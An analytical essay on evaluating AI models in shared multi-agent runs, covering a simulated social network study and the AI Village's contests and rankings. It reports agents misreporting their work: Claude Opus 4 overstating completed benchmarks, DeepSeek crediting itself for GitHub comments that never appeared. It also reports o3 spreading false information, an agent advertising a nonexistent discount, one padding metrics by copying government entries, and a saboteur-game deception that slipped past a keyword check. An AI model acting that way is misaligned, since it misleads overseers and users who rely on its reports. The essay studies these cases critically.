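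The personas are unlikely to explain the difference between the models. When Roytburg and Ippolito reassigned the models within one set of personas, gpt-oss kept its positive H values and Magistral-Small its negative ones. They also compared the same persona on the two models while leaving the other assignments unchanged. The persona drew 11.5 comments per post on gpt-oss and 8.9 on Magistral-Small, 23 per cent fewer.

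The evidence that Magistral ranked last is weaker. Roytburg and Ippolito call it the only model with negative incoming engagement overall, but their tables also give GLM-4 and Gemma negative averages. GLM-4 also did worse than Magistral on comments per post in networks of two, three and four models, though not after Roytburg and Ippolito adjusted for post length. The evidence supports saying that agents tended to pass over Magistral's posts, but not ranking all five models.

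### Why the effect changes with the mixture

Agents seem more drawn to gpt-oss and more likely to avoid Magistral in networks with more models. The table gives the average H that each model received from agents on other models. The four-model column covers the 24 runs without Gemma.

| Model | Two models | Three models | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.27 | +0.48 | +0.93 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.12 |
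| GLM-4-32B | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.45 |
| Magistral-Small | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.07 | −0.27 | – |

Part of this growth is arithmetic, because an author twice as attractive as each of its rivals gets a higher H when it has more rivals. In runs with two models, gpt-oss agents received 65 per cent of all comments and the other model's agents 35 per cent. With three models, gpt-oss agents received 50 per cent and each rival an average of 25 per cent. Their advantage over an average rival hardly changed, from about 1.9 to 1 to 2 to 1, but their comments rose from 1.3 times a fair share of one half to 1.5 times a fair share of one third.

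The jump with four models is too large for this explanation. An author with a 2-to-1 advantage over each of three rivals would receive two fifths of the comments, or 1.6 times its fair share. That would give an H of about +0.6, but the observed H is +0.93.

Group size may account for some of the rest, because the networks with more models also had more agents. In separate test runs, all with three models, Roytburg and Ippolito raised the proportion of agents active at each step from 30 to 60 and then 100 per cent. H for gpt-oss rose from +0.27 to +0.54 and then +0.64. At the usual 30 per cent, about twelve agents act per step in a network of 40, compared with six in a network of 20. Running a network of 40 agents on just two models would help separate the effect of the number of agents from that of the number of models.

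A model's H also depends on which rivals are present. An appendix covers 39 further four-model runs that included Gemma, which came last in 30 of them. Magistral's average H was −0.70 without Gemma, but −0.19 when Gemma replaced Qwen. Magistral was presumably just as able to write posts in both networks, but its posts competed with a different set for attention.

Models can also change one another's behaviour in ways that a fixed level of appeal doesn't capture. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), groups of ten agents tried to agree on a word. In one group, eight agents running Qwen and TinyLlama models settled on "sol", while two running Yi models kept using "vel". Groups made up only of Yi agents could reach agreement, so the failure came from the combination. Combinations may differ partly because some models are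 more similar to each other than others. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that models cooperated more in games when their internal representations of text were more alike.

### Model and persona as predictors

Roytburg and Ippolito also measure how much of the variance in comments per post each factor explains. If a factor explains 10 per cent of the variance, using it to predict comments per post gives a squared error a tenth lower than predicting the average for every agent. An agent's own model explained 10.2 per cent in runs with two models, 15.6 per cent with three and 31.7 per cent with four. The persona explained 8.6, 7.0 and 5.6 per cent respectively.

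These figures come from the same data that Roytburg and Ippolito used to fit the predictions. This overstates how much the persona explains, because 43 personas offer more ways to match chance patterns than five models do. On data held back for testing, model and persona each explained about 7 per cent with two models. With four, the model explained 32 per cent, while predicting from the persona was worse than guessing the average.

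The rise in explained variance from 10.2 per cent with two models to 31.7 per cent with four overstates how much more models mattered. In a two-model run, an agent's own model is a poor predictor because its rival may be strong or weak. Adding the identities of the other models in the run raised the explained variance to 27.8 per cent with two models and 26.7 per cent with three. The figure stayed at 31.7 per cent with four, because those runs always had the same line-up and an agent's own model already identified its rivals. This fuller measure hardly grows with the number of models, although it also picks up differences in how busy whole runs were.

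The comparison with the persona depends on the choice of models too. Roytburg and Ippolito repeated the analysis five times, each time dropping every run that contained a particular model. The table gives the percentage of variance explained by an agent's own model and by its persona:

| Model left out | Two models: model | Two models: persona | Three models: model | Three models: persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
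| None | 10.2 | 8.6 | 15.6 | 7.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.7 | 10.4 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| Magistral-Small | 25.2 | 9.2 | 18.8 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.2 | 12.4 | 19.2 | 14.2 |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.3 | 13.3 | 10.7 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.1 | 7.8 | 18.9 | 6.8 |

In two-model runs without Qwen or GLM-4, the persona mattered more than the model. In the four-model runs, whether an agent ran on gpt-oss explained 28.8 per cent of the variance by itself, so the large effect of model choice in those runs came mostly from gpt-oss, which was unusual among the models.

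### How the text carries the effect

Agents couldn't see which model had written a post, so the model could affect them mainly through the text. The models' writing differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a text 92 per cent of the time. Roytburg and Ippolito trained the classifier on the words and letter sequences in 145,090 posts and comments. GLM-4 favoured praise such as "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply", while gpt-oss wrote about audit trails and cryptographic proofs. The agents still played their characters, since a similar classifier picked the right persona out of 43 for about a third of the texts, compared with 2.3 per cent by chance.

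The next step was to predict comments per post from four kinds of information:

| Information | Variance explained alone | Lost when removed from the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 19.2% | 1.6 points |
| Length of posts | 17.5% | 5.1 points |
| Model | 9.6% | 0.1 points |
| Persona | 5.7% | 0.8 points |

All four together explained 25.9 per cent of the variation. Knowing the model barely improves a prediction that already uses style and length. The model affects both of these features, and they account for nearly all of its measured effect.

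Posts by gpt-oss were longer than average, and adjusting for length roughly halved its lead in comments per post, but it still ranked first in every size of network. Style is harder to separate from the model than length is, because an agent's model can be identified from the style measures about 80 per cent of the time. A measure of "technical vocabulary" may partly just indicate that gpt-oss wrote the post, so the regression can't show that GLM-4 would get more comments by writing the same way.

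Researchers could test this by having a model rewrite gpt-oss's posts in GLM-4's style, or shorten them to the average length, and then showing the original and edited versions to the same readers. They would also need personas from outside Moltbook, because a pool with many characters interested in security and cryptocurrency may be an unusually good audience for posts about audit trails.

A simpler game gives some support to the view that content matters. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents exchanged meaningless five-letter labels until they agreed on one. Each model started with its own label. When a group mixed larger and smaller models from one family, the most capable model's label won most often, in all seven families tested. But when three models of similar size from different families competed, their labels won 39, 36 and 25 per cent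 of the time, close to an even split. The models in Roytburg and Ippolito's network were also of broadly similar size, yet gpt-oss, the smallest, drew the most comments. Models of similar size had similar influence when they exchanged only random labels, but not when they wrote their own posts.

### How far the result reaches

The attraction of gpt-oss depends on the cap on posts. When Roytburg and Ippolito removed the cap in a few test runs, GLM-4 wrote 74 to 83 per cent of all posts and collected comments because it posted so much. In the three-model network, the H for gpt-oss fell from +0.27 to −0.52. The study therefore shows which model's posts attract more comments when each model posts about equally often, but not which model would dominate a site without a cap.

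Qwen's preference for gpt-oss also depended on the feed. It rose from +0.19 to +0.35 when the feed was close to random, and disappeared when all agents saw the same ranking. Roytburg and Ippolito take this as evidence that the ranking didn't create the preference, which seems right. The result also means a site with a strict common ranking could hide the preference entirely.

An agent may comment to object, so a comment isn't necessarily a sign of approval or influence. Agents couldn't vote on posts, send private messages or work together on anything, and they may have commented without much thought. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found quick but shallow exchanges and a lot of duplicated text on the real Moltbook. Roytburg and Ippolito's simulations took only 1.5 to 2.5 hours each. gpt-oss's lead appeared in the first quarter of the comments and shrank somewhat afterwards,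 so it didn't depend on a long history. But the study provides little evidence about habits that take weeks to form. None of the models was a leading developer's best system.

Tests with actual tasks can also rotate models across roles. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which one model wrote code and another reviewed it, using all six ordered pairings of three models. The mixed pairs still shared blind spots. Testing every pairing showed that these blind spots were not specific to one model in one role, which a single fixed pairing could not have shown.

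### Whether mixing models widens a conversation

Roytburg and Ippolito always mixed at least two models, so they can't say whether an agent wrote differently than it would have among copies of itself. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, included single-model groups, but they asked whether agents left to talk without a topic would keep finding new things to talk about.

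In Kong and colleagues' main experiment, three agents on the same model talked for 1,000 rounds. The researchers converted each ten rounds of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far later text moved from the opening. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning moved only slightly from the start before levelling off. The distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten averaged 0.19, on a scale where 0 means the same meaning. In a separate comparison on six matched topics, human discussions on Reddit moved further from their starting points (0.51) than the agents' discussions did (0.37).

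Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse, which is a strong term for some of the changes they measured. One index of the range of meanings fell only from 0.716 to 0.696 between the first and last thirds of a conversation. There is better evidence that the agents stayed near where they began. A single agent that read only its own earlier text followed a similar pattern, so agreement between agents may not be the cause.

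Mixing models produced no statistically reliable increase in the range of meanings. Kong and colleagues replaced three copies of one model with three agents, one each on GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4, and left the other settings unchanged. They tested only this combination, in three runs of 200 rounds, and so few runs could miss a moderate increase.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different outcomes. Models can write about the same narrow range of subjects in recognisably different ways. In Kong and colleagues' single-model conversations, a classifier identified the model 97.4 per cent of the time and did no worse late in the conversation than early on. Roytburg and Ippolito found similarly clear differences between models in mixed networks, and these differences affected which agents received comments.

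Findings from conversation without a goal may also not apply to tasks with right and wrong answers. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that, on formal logic problems, a mixed group of eight agents beat the best single-model group of the same size by up to 14 percentage points. A different model can help such a group by supplying a correct answer that the others missed, whereas a new remark in an aimless conversation has no such advantage over a familiar one.

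*Collective Emergent Alignment* (2026) sets out a design in which teams of three agents answer questions by combining separate pieces of evidence. The design compares eight mixed-model teams with six single-model teams and rotates which model receives which piece. Each team exchanges messages for only two rounds, so it is practical to repeat the comparison over many questions.

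## Why rankings of models from shared runs are unreliable

Few experiments rotate models across tasks or roles, but people still use shared runs to compare models. In her review of 2025, Tekofsky writes that "Claude agents led on nearly every goal" in the AI Village. This is probably a fair description of what the organisers saw, but it is much weaker evidence that Claude models are better agents, because the agents had different histories, tools and amounts of help, and each agent affected the others' performance.

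Nineteen models worked on 16 goals between April and December 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of the money in the first fundraiser. Claude Opus 4 made a profit of $126 in the merchandise contest, against about $40 for its competitors, and Tekofsky credits it with the only "skillful" win in the games contest. When the agents wrote for the newsletter site Substack, Claude Opus 4.5 had the most popular blog, with 98 subscribers in a week. Other developers' models clearly won two goals. OpenAI's o3 won the debates, and DeepSeek-V3.2 won a chess tournament with the help of Stockfish, a chess program. Tekofsky doesn't name winners for the other ten goals, and some of them, such as giving each other therapy, weren't really contests.

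Anthropic also had more agents competing than any other developer. Claudes were two of the four agents in the merchandise contest and three of the seven in the games contest. Suppose all the agents were equally good, and a Claude had a 45 per cent chance of winning each goal only because there were more Claudes. Claudes would then win at least four goals out of six about a quarter of the time. Ten Claude wins out of twelve would be much stronger evidence that Claudes were better, since luck would produce that result less than 1 per cent of the time.

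### From a higher score to a better agent

To get from "scored higher in the Village" to "is the better agent", one has to accept all of these premises:

1. The record correctly shows which agent scored higher.
2. The score measures the ability in question.
3. The agent earned the score through its own work.
4. The agents had the same time, tools, instructions and starting memory.
5. The gap is larger than two copies of one model would show by chance.
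6. The order would be the same among other companions.

The merchandise contest is the strongest evidence for the ranking, because it had a clear measure and Binksmith checked the sales accounts himself. Opus almost certainly made the most money.

Profit is a reasonable measure of skill at selling, though it also rewards methods that a shop's owner might not want. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4*, the agent built several articles around a "mystery discount" that turned out not to exist, and o3 published an exposé. The agents also didn't earn their profits alone, because viewers could write in the chat during the first part of the contest and some of the customers were viewers.

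The agents had unequal chances to sell anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro took about two weeks to list its first T-shirt, which left it only a few days for sales. The result is a fair test of which agent can run an online shop by clicking on a screen, but it is almost no evidence of how well Gemini would have sold T-shirts if somebody had listed them for it.

AI Digest ran the contest once, so nobody knows how much Opus's profit would vary between runs. Gemini made $22 on four orders, or $5.50 an order. At that rate, Opus's $86 lead amounts to about 16 orders. Better marketing could explain that lead, but so could a few viewers who liked Opus and bought several items each.

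### How companions can reverse the order

An agent's score in a shared run depends on its model, its companions and its history, as well as on chance:

score = f(model, companions, history) + chance

Interference from other agents in a shared run can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, agent A scores 10 alone and agent B scores 8. Agent C then joins them and keeps sending false reports. A trusts the reports and loses 4 points to useless work, while B is sceptical and loses only 1, so B now leads by 7 to 6.

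| | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 10 | 8 | A |
| Loss from C's false reports | −4 | −1 | |
| In the shared run | 6 | 7 | B |

Both results are correct. Someone who plans to use one agent by itself should go by the solo scores and choose A, while someone whose agent will have to work with agents like C should go by the shared run and choose B. Interference changes the order only when it affects some agents more than others. If C had lowered both agents' scores by 4 points, A would still have led by 6 to 4.

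Tekofsky accepts that her findings on relative performance "reflect the multi-agent context, not isolated capabilities". In October 2025, for example, each agent had to build a personal website. According to AI Digest's timeline, Grok 4 got stuck for days, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built and published Grok's site from scratch. Anyone counting finished websites would have credited Grok with Claude's work, and Claude lost time it could have spent on its own site.

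This example suggests that interference may have made Claude's lead look smaller than it was. The false contact list may have had the same effect, since two of the three agents that believed o3 were Claudes. But in the games contest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained by following Opus to 2048. Readers can't tell from the scores alone whether to adjust Claude's lead up or down.

### Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5

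The Village normally has one copy of each model, so a trait of that copy looks like a trait of the model. The main exception is a second Claude Opus 4.5, which AI Digest added on 26 January 2026 with a scaffold based on Claude Code. Over four months, Binksmith and his colleagues noticed no major difference in competence between the copies. He concludes that the Village's scaffold probably doesn't hold models back much compared with the best general-purpose scaffolds.

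The copies did differ in how they worked, as figures from AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)* and from AI Digest's page on the original copy show:

| | Village scaffold | Claude Code scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Computer actions per hour | 118 | 32 |
| Chat messages per hour | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Instructions given minus instructions received, per hour | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Rank among 16 agents for directing others | 2nd | 14th |

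The gap in actions may mean little, since one typed command can replace many clicks. The gap in directing others is more surprising. Someone who saw that chart without the names would probably think the copies were two different models, one that leads and one that follows. The second copy's exact rank isn't important, since several agents had similar scores. The scaffold is only one possible cause of the gaps, because the copies also spent different numbers of hours in the Village and worked on partly different goals.

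The two copies had opposite results in the saboteur game. The original got caught after defending the addition of omelettes. The second copy, according to its profile, smuggled in the Cockatrice, a mythical monster that it described as laying eggs. The automatic check missed the reference because it looked only for words such as "egg" and "easter". AI Digest's count of two successful references seems to leave this one out. Two equally good players will often produce one success and one failure. If the copies had come from different developers, an observer might have concluded that one developer's models are better at deception.

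Binksmith's comparison is some evidence that the Village's scaffold doesn't seriously handicap Claude. But a fair ranking also requires that the scaffold suit every developer's models equally well, and AI Digest tried a second scaffold only with a Claude model. An OpenAI or Google model might have gained more from the switch.

His comparison is also based on impressions, and the second copy had some bad luck. GitHub hid its proposed changes from everyone else, so other agents had to resubmit its work, and Google's sign-in page blocked it for long periods. Without these obstacles, it might have seemed the more capable copy.

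### Memory, arrival and removal

An agent's memory gives it a different starting point from its competitors. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried its list of supposed faults from one goal to the next. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, had an individual goal in 2026 of gaining Substack subscribers, but admitted it had "genuinely forgotten" the goal until Binksmith reminded it in June. Its subscriber count up to then depended partly on whether its notes mentioned the goal, not only on how well it wrote.

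Arrival and departure dates matter most in the first fundraiser. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only agent that took part from beginning to end, while GPT-4o left on the 12th day, according to Tekofsky's recap. At the same daily rate, an agent that stays for 38 days raises about three times as much as one that stays for 12. GPT-4o would probably have raised little even if it had stayed, since it kept putting itself to sleep.

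Agents that arrived later faced another disadvantage. By the time o3 and GPT-4.1 joined, Sonnet had already set up the donation page and the Twitter account. o3 made images for the campaign instead. It is hard to say how much money this supporting work raised, and a comparison that credits donations to the agent that runs the donation page would give o3 no credit for the images.

Retiring agents can also bias comparisons between developers. If a developer has two agents that score 10 and 4, its average is 7. When the weaker one leaves, the average rises to 10, though neither agent has improved. AI Digest retired Grok 4 in October 2025 because the model couldn't work out how to use the Village's tools, and o3 a month later for spreading false information. Anthropic also benefited when Claude 3.5 Sonnet left, since it had tried much the same things as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and done them worse.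 Counting every agent that ever took part would remove this bias only if each had stayed long enough to score.

### Rooms, instructions and tools

All the agents shared one chat in 2025, so the division into #best and #rest affects only later comparisons. AI Digest's *Compete to be the best AI Assistant!* describes a five-day contest in the summer of 2026, which the agents in #best ended by voting unanimously for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 4.7 was in #rest that week, where it wrote 1,000 essays and got perfect scores in four text adventure games. The two Claudes had different tasks and were grouped with different agents, so their results don't establish which is the better assistant.

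The extra instructions for Gemini agents may well raise their scores by preventing mistakes. But the limit of one tool call per response means a Gemini agent needs two turns to click on a box and type in it, while an agent without that limit may need only one.

DeepSeek's win in the chess tournament shows how much a tool can contribute to a result. The staff found that the only checkmates came from agents that let Stockfish choose their moves. DeepSeek has no graphical interface, but a terminal is enough to run a chess program. Its win is therefore evidence that it used Stockfish effectively, not that it plays chess well. Correcting for this confound by leaving the result out would make Claude's record look stronger, because DeepSeek's win is one of only two clear wins for other developers' models.

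Most of the 2025 goals also tested how well an agent could use a graphical interface. Tekofsky expects that agents which struggle with one would do better on text-only tasks. She compares newer and older Claude models by their output. Opus 4.5 played 15 chess matches to 3.7 Sonnet's 8, and made 18 exhibits for a digital museum to Sonnet's 8. But according to AI Digest's profile, Opus also found an access token for the chess site Lichess, which lets a program send moves without clicking. Part of its lead in chess may therefore reflect its ability to find a better method, rather than greater speed with the same method.

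### Help from people and the two fundraisers

Viewers' help is the hardest of these factors to separate from the agents' own ability, as the repeat of the first fundraiser shows. The 2026 figures come from AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can for it* (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Hours logged | 66 | 93 |
| Money per hour | $30 | $5.50 |
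| Public could write in the chat | Yes | No |
| Staff had to approve unsolicited messages | No | Yes, from the 13th day |

A higher score in a shared run does not necessarily mean a better agent. The models of spring 2025 raised about four times as much money as those of spring 2026, but Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, says the earlier models were obviously not four times as good at raising it. She considers the newer agents much more capable in general. They made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, while the 2025 agents had trouble sharing an image.

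Her main explanation is that fewer people followed the second fundraiser, and viewers had been the main donors to the first. The public could no longer talk to the agents in the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer a novelty. The agents had also just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village, and they aimed most of their appeals at other AIs. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Few of the site's readers probably had money to donate.

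For almost two weeks, the 2026 agents also believed that the 2025 total, their target, was $232. They celebrated beating it, and may have tried less hard, until Binksmith gave them the real figure. That same day, AI Digest introduced the tool for requesting approval to contact people, and a fault in it lost all of the day's requests.

People still helped some agents more than others. A supporter called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which the agent had assumed it couldn't do, and reported broken links and misleading thank-you letters. Only 17 people donated, so the total depended on such individuals, and one more gift of $200 would have raised it by almost 40 per cent.

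Tekofsky calls the Village a field experiment, closer to anthropology than to laboratory work. She doesn't rank the two years by the money they raised, and the same caution should apply to ranking agents within a single year. Comparing agents within 2025 is safer than comparing across years, because they appealed to the same public in the same weeks, but they may not have received equal help and attention. Anyone who wanted to support the whole group could give through a page that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had set up, and Sonnet's Twitter account had hundreds of followers. Sonnet's success probably came from both skill and an early start, and we can't tell from the total it raised how much each contributed.

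### Who keeps the score

Many of the Village's goals had no sales account or donation page to check, so the results depend on what the agents reported. In summer 2025, Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests on the benchmark the agents had designed, but Tekofsky found that it had done only a fraction of them. AI Digest's timeline still contains a summary in which Opus "blazed through 50+ benchmarks".

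Two accounts of the games contest name different winners. Tekofsky names Claude Opus 4, while the timeline lists Claude Opus 4.1 as the likely winner because of a Mahjong Solitaire win that never happened. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.1* also includes this false claim. Both supposed winners are Claude models, so the error affects the comparison between models but not between developers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's summaries, so it often described contests between Claude models and their rivals. In one error that made a rival look worse, it wrote that Gemini never listed a product in the merchandise contest. But its summaries also describe Claude agents' failures bluntly, and a few errors are too little evidence to tell whether it favours Claude models. Researchers could test this by having models from several developers summarise the same logs with the agents' names removed.

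An agent's score can depend heavily on whether another agent checks its claims. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the goal of building relationships with agents outside the Village, and it awarded itself points for them. It reported posting seven technical comments on GitHub. According to AI Digest's profile of DeepSeek, Claude Opus 4.8 found that none had appeared, and DeepSeek's score fell from 98 to about 30.

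Even an accurate count can measure the wrong thing. AI Digest's *Compete to report on breaking news before it breaks* describes a contest in which agents tried to report news before the major outlets. Several agents turned to old government documents. The second Claude Opus 4.5 went from 2,700 "stories" to more than 400,000 in a few days by copying entries from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and would have won easily on volume. At the end, each agent had to choose its five best stories. This is a better test of news judgement, but the result depends on who judges the stories.

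### How much the recurring patterns count

"Claude agents led on nearly every goal" is a comparison, and readers who see only that line will take it as a ranking. AI Digest can reasonably reply that it never claimed to have measured which model is best. Tekofsky's review describes the Village's events as existence proofs, and its limitations section covers the single copies, the scaffold, interference and the focus on screens.

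Some evidence also supports the comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in the spring, Claude Opus 4 in early summer and Claude Opus 4.5 in winter. Each had its own memory, so one strange set of notes can't explain all three results. A quirk of one task is also unlikely to explain them, because raising money, selling T-shirts and gaining subscribers are quite different tasks.

Claude models' repeated wins don't show that they are better agents, because the agents pursued all three goals in the same scaffold, and success in each depended on attracting the Village's small audience. If the scaffold suited Claude models best, they would keep leading even if they weren't better agents. More wins under the same conditions wouldn't show which explanation is right.

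Tekofsky also finds that Claude agents exaggerate their achievements. If they do so more than other agents, they will look better than they are on every goal whose result depends on their own reports. This doesn't apply to the merchandise contest, where the staff checked the profits, but it may apply to the benchmark.

Traits shared by a developer's models also don't always carry over to later ones. Tekofsky describes OpenAI's agents as prone to neglecting their goals, citing o3 and GPT-5, which both worked on spreadsheets for weeks. But she reports that GPT-5.2 didn't abandon its goals in this way.

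Together, the 2025 results are moderate evidence that a Claude agent in the Village was more likely than an OpenAI agent to keep working on its assigned goal. They are weak evidence that Claude models were more capable in general, because persistence in this scaffold is only one part of ability. They provide almost no evidence about models either company has released since.

### Designs that could support a ranking

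Most of these problems have a known remedy, though no single design deals with all of them.

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Other agents help or hinder | Solo runs, and group runs that leave out one model at a time |
| One copy per model | Several fresh copies of each model |
| Different memories | Restarts from the same saved state |
| Unequal roles | Rotation |
| Different arrival dates, and removals | One starting date for all, with every agent kept in the results |
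| Separate rooms | Random assignment to rooms |
| Unequal instructions and tools | Each model in at least two scaffolds |
| Screen-based tasks | The same task once on a screen and once in a terminal |
| Human help | A closed chat, or the same help for every agent |
| Self-reported success | Blind scoring of the finished work |

Solo runs and runs with one model left out are most useful in combination. In the invented example, the solo runs would give A 10 points and B 8. A run without C would show whether A and B still scored 10 and 8 when run together. If they did, C must have caused their losses of 4 and 1 in the full group. Testing four agents this way takes nine runs before any repetition: one with the full group, four with one agent left out and four solo.

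The solo runs would have to be as long as the group runs. Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's intelligence over weeks is a different quality from its intelligence on short tasks. If they are right, a short solo test can't replace a long one. A long solo run also gives the agent time to fill its memory with its own mistakes, and the comparison should include that effect.

Restarting from a saved state keeps the agents' histories fixed while the experimenter changes one thing, such as the model behind one agent. The Village is well suited to this because AI Digest has kept the agents' past memories. But a restart can't restore the outside world. The agents keep their Twitter followers, people remember the emails they received, and, as Tekofsky points out, the first fundraiser run by AI agents has already happened. Developers also withdraw models. Akkil and colleagues name the closest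 available successor for such cases, but a repeat with that model doesn't test the original.

In blind scoring, the judge sees the work but doesn't know which agent did it. Removing the names doesn't guarantee this, because a model's style can reveal its identity, as it did in the simulated social network. It is therefore safest to judge results that don't depend on style, such as whether a program runs or how much money reached an account.

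*Agent Island* (2026) uses many short games instead of a few long runs. Agents make public pitches, message each other privately and vote one another out until one wins. The players have anonymised labels, and the published data covers 999 completed games with 49 models. If each game had five players, for example, each model would have played about 100 times on average. By comparison, each model in the Village took part in a given goal only once.

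The games yield a skill estimate for each model through a Plackett–Luce model, a standard way of turning the results of many contests into a ranking. It gives each player a skill s, and the chance that A wins against B and C is:

P(A wins) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B) + s(C))

This formula assumes that the odds between A and B stay the same whoever else is playing. If A has a skill of 10 and B has a skill of 8, A is 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 times as likely to win as B, whether or not C is playing. Interference like that in the invented example breaks this assumption, because A is ahead of B when C is absent but behind when C is present. The skill estimates would then be a compromise that depended on how often A and B had played with C.

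With enough different line-ups, such a compromise is still useful because it shows how a model does on average against that pool of opponents, which is more than one fixed group can show. The dataset contains only games that finished with a clear winner, so it could make a model look better than it is if the model's errors tend to end games early. A high rank in a game of persuasion and voting also doesn't guarantee that the model can run a shop.

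Long runs are expensive to repeat. Four models can fill four roles in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Binksmith estimated that the Village costs $10,000 a month, so running each arrangement for a month would cost about $240,000. That estimate covers some 15 agents working four hours a day. If costs fall in proportion to the number of agents, a group of four would cost about $2,700 a month, and all 24 runs about $64,000. The total would be much higher at the Village's present size. The AI Village newsletter still gives $10,000 a month, but that figure is probably out of date because the working day has doubled since Binksmith's estimate.

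Four runs are enough for every model to play every role once, at a cost of $40,000 for groups of the Village's earlier size. The saving comes at the price of precision. Suppose that a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of σ, and that the scores are independent. The difference between two models' averages over n runs then has a standard error of:

σ × √(2 ÷ n)

The standard error of the difference is 0.71σ with four runs and 0.29σ with 24. As a rule of thumb, a difference should be at least two standard errors before anyone relies on it, so four runs could detect only gaps of about 1.4σ or more, while 24 could detect gaps of about 0.6σ or more. AI Digest has run most of its goals only once, and σ can't be estimated from a single run.

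Doing 24 month-long runs one after another would take two years, and developers might withdraw some of the models before the end. Doing them all at the same time would take a month, but if the task were to raise money from the public, the 24 groups of agents would be appealing to many of the same donors, and each group's total would depend on the other 23.
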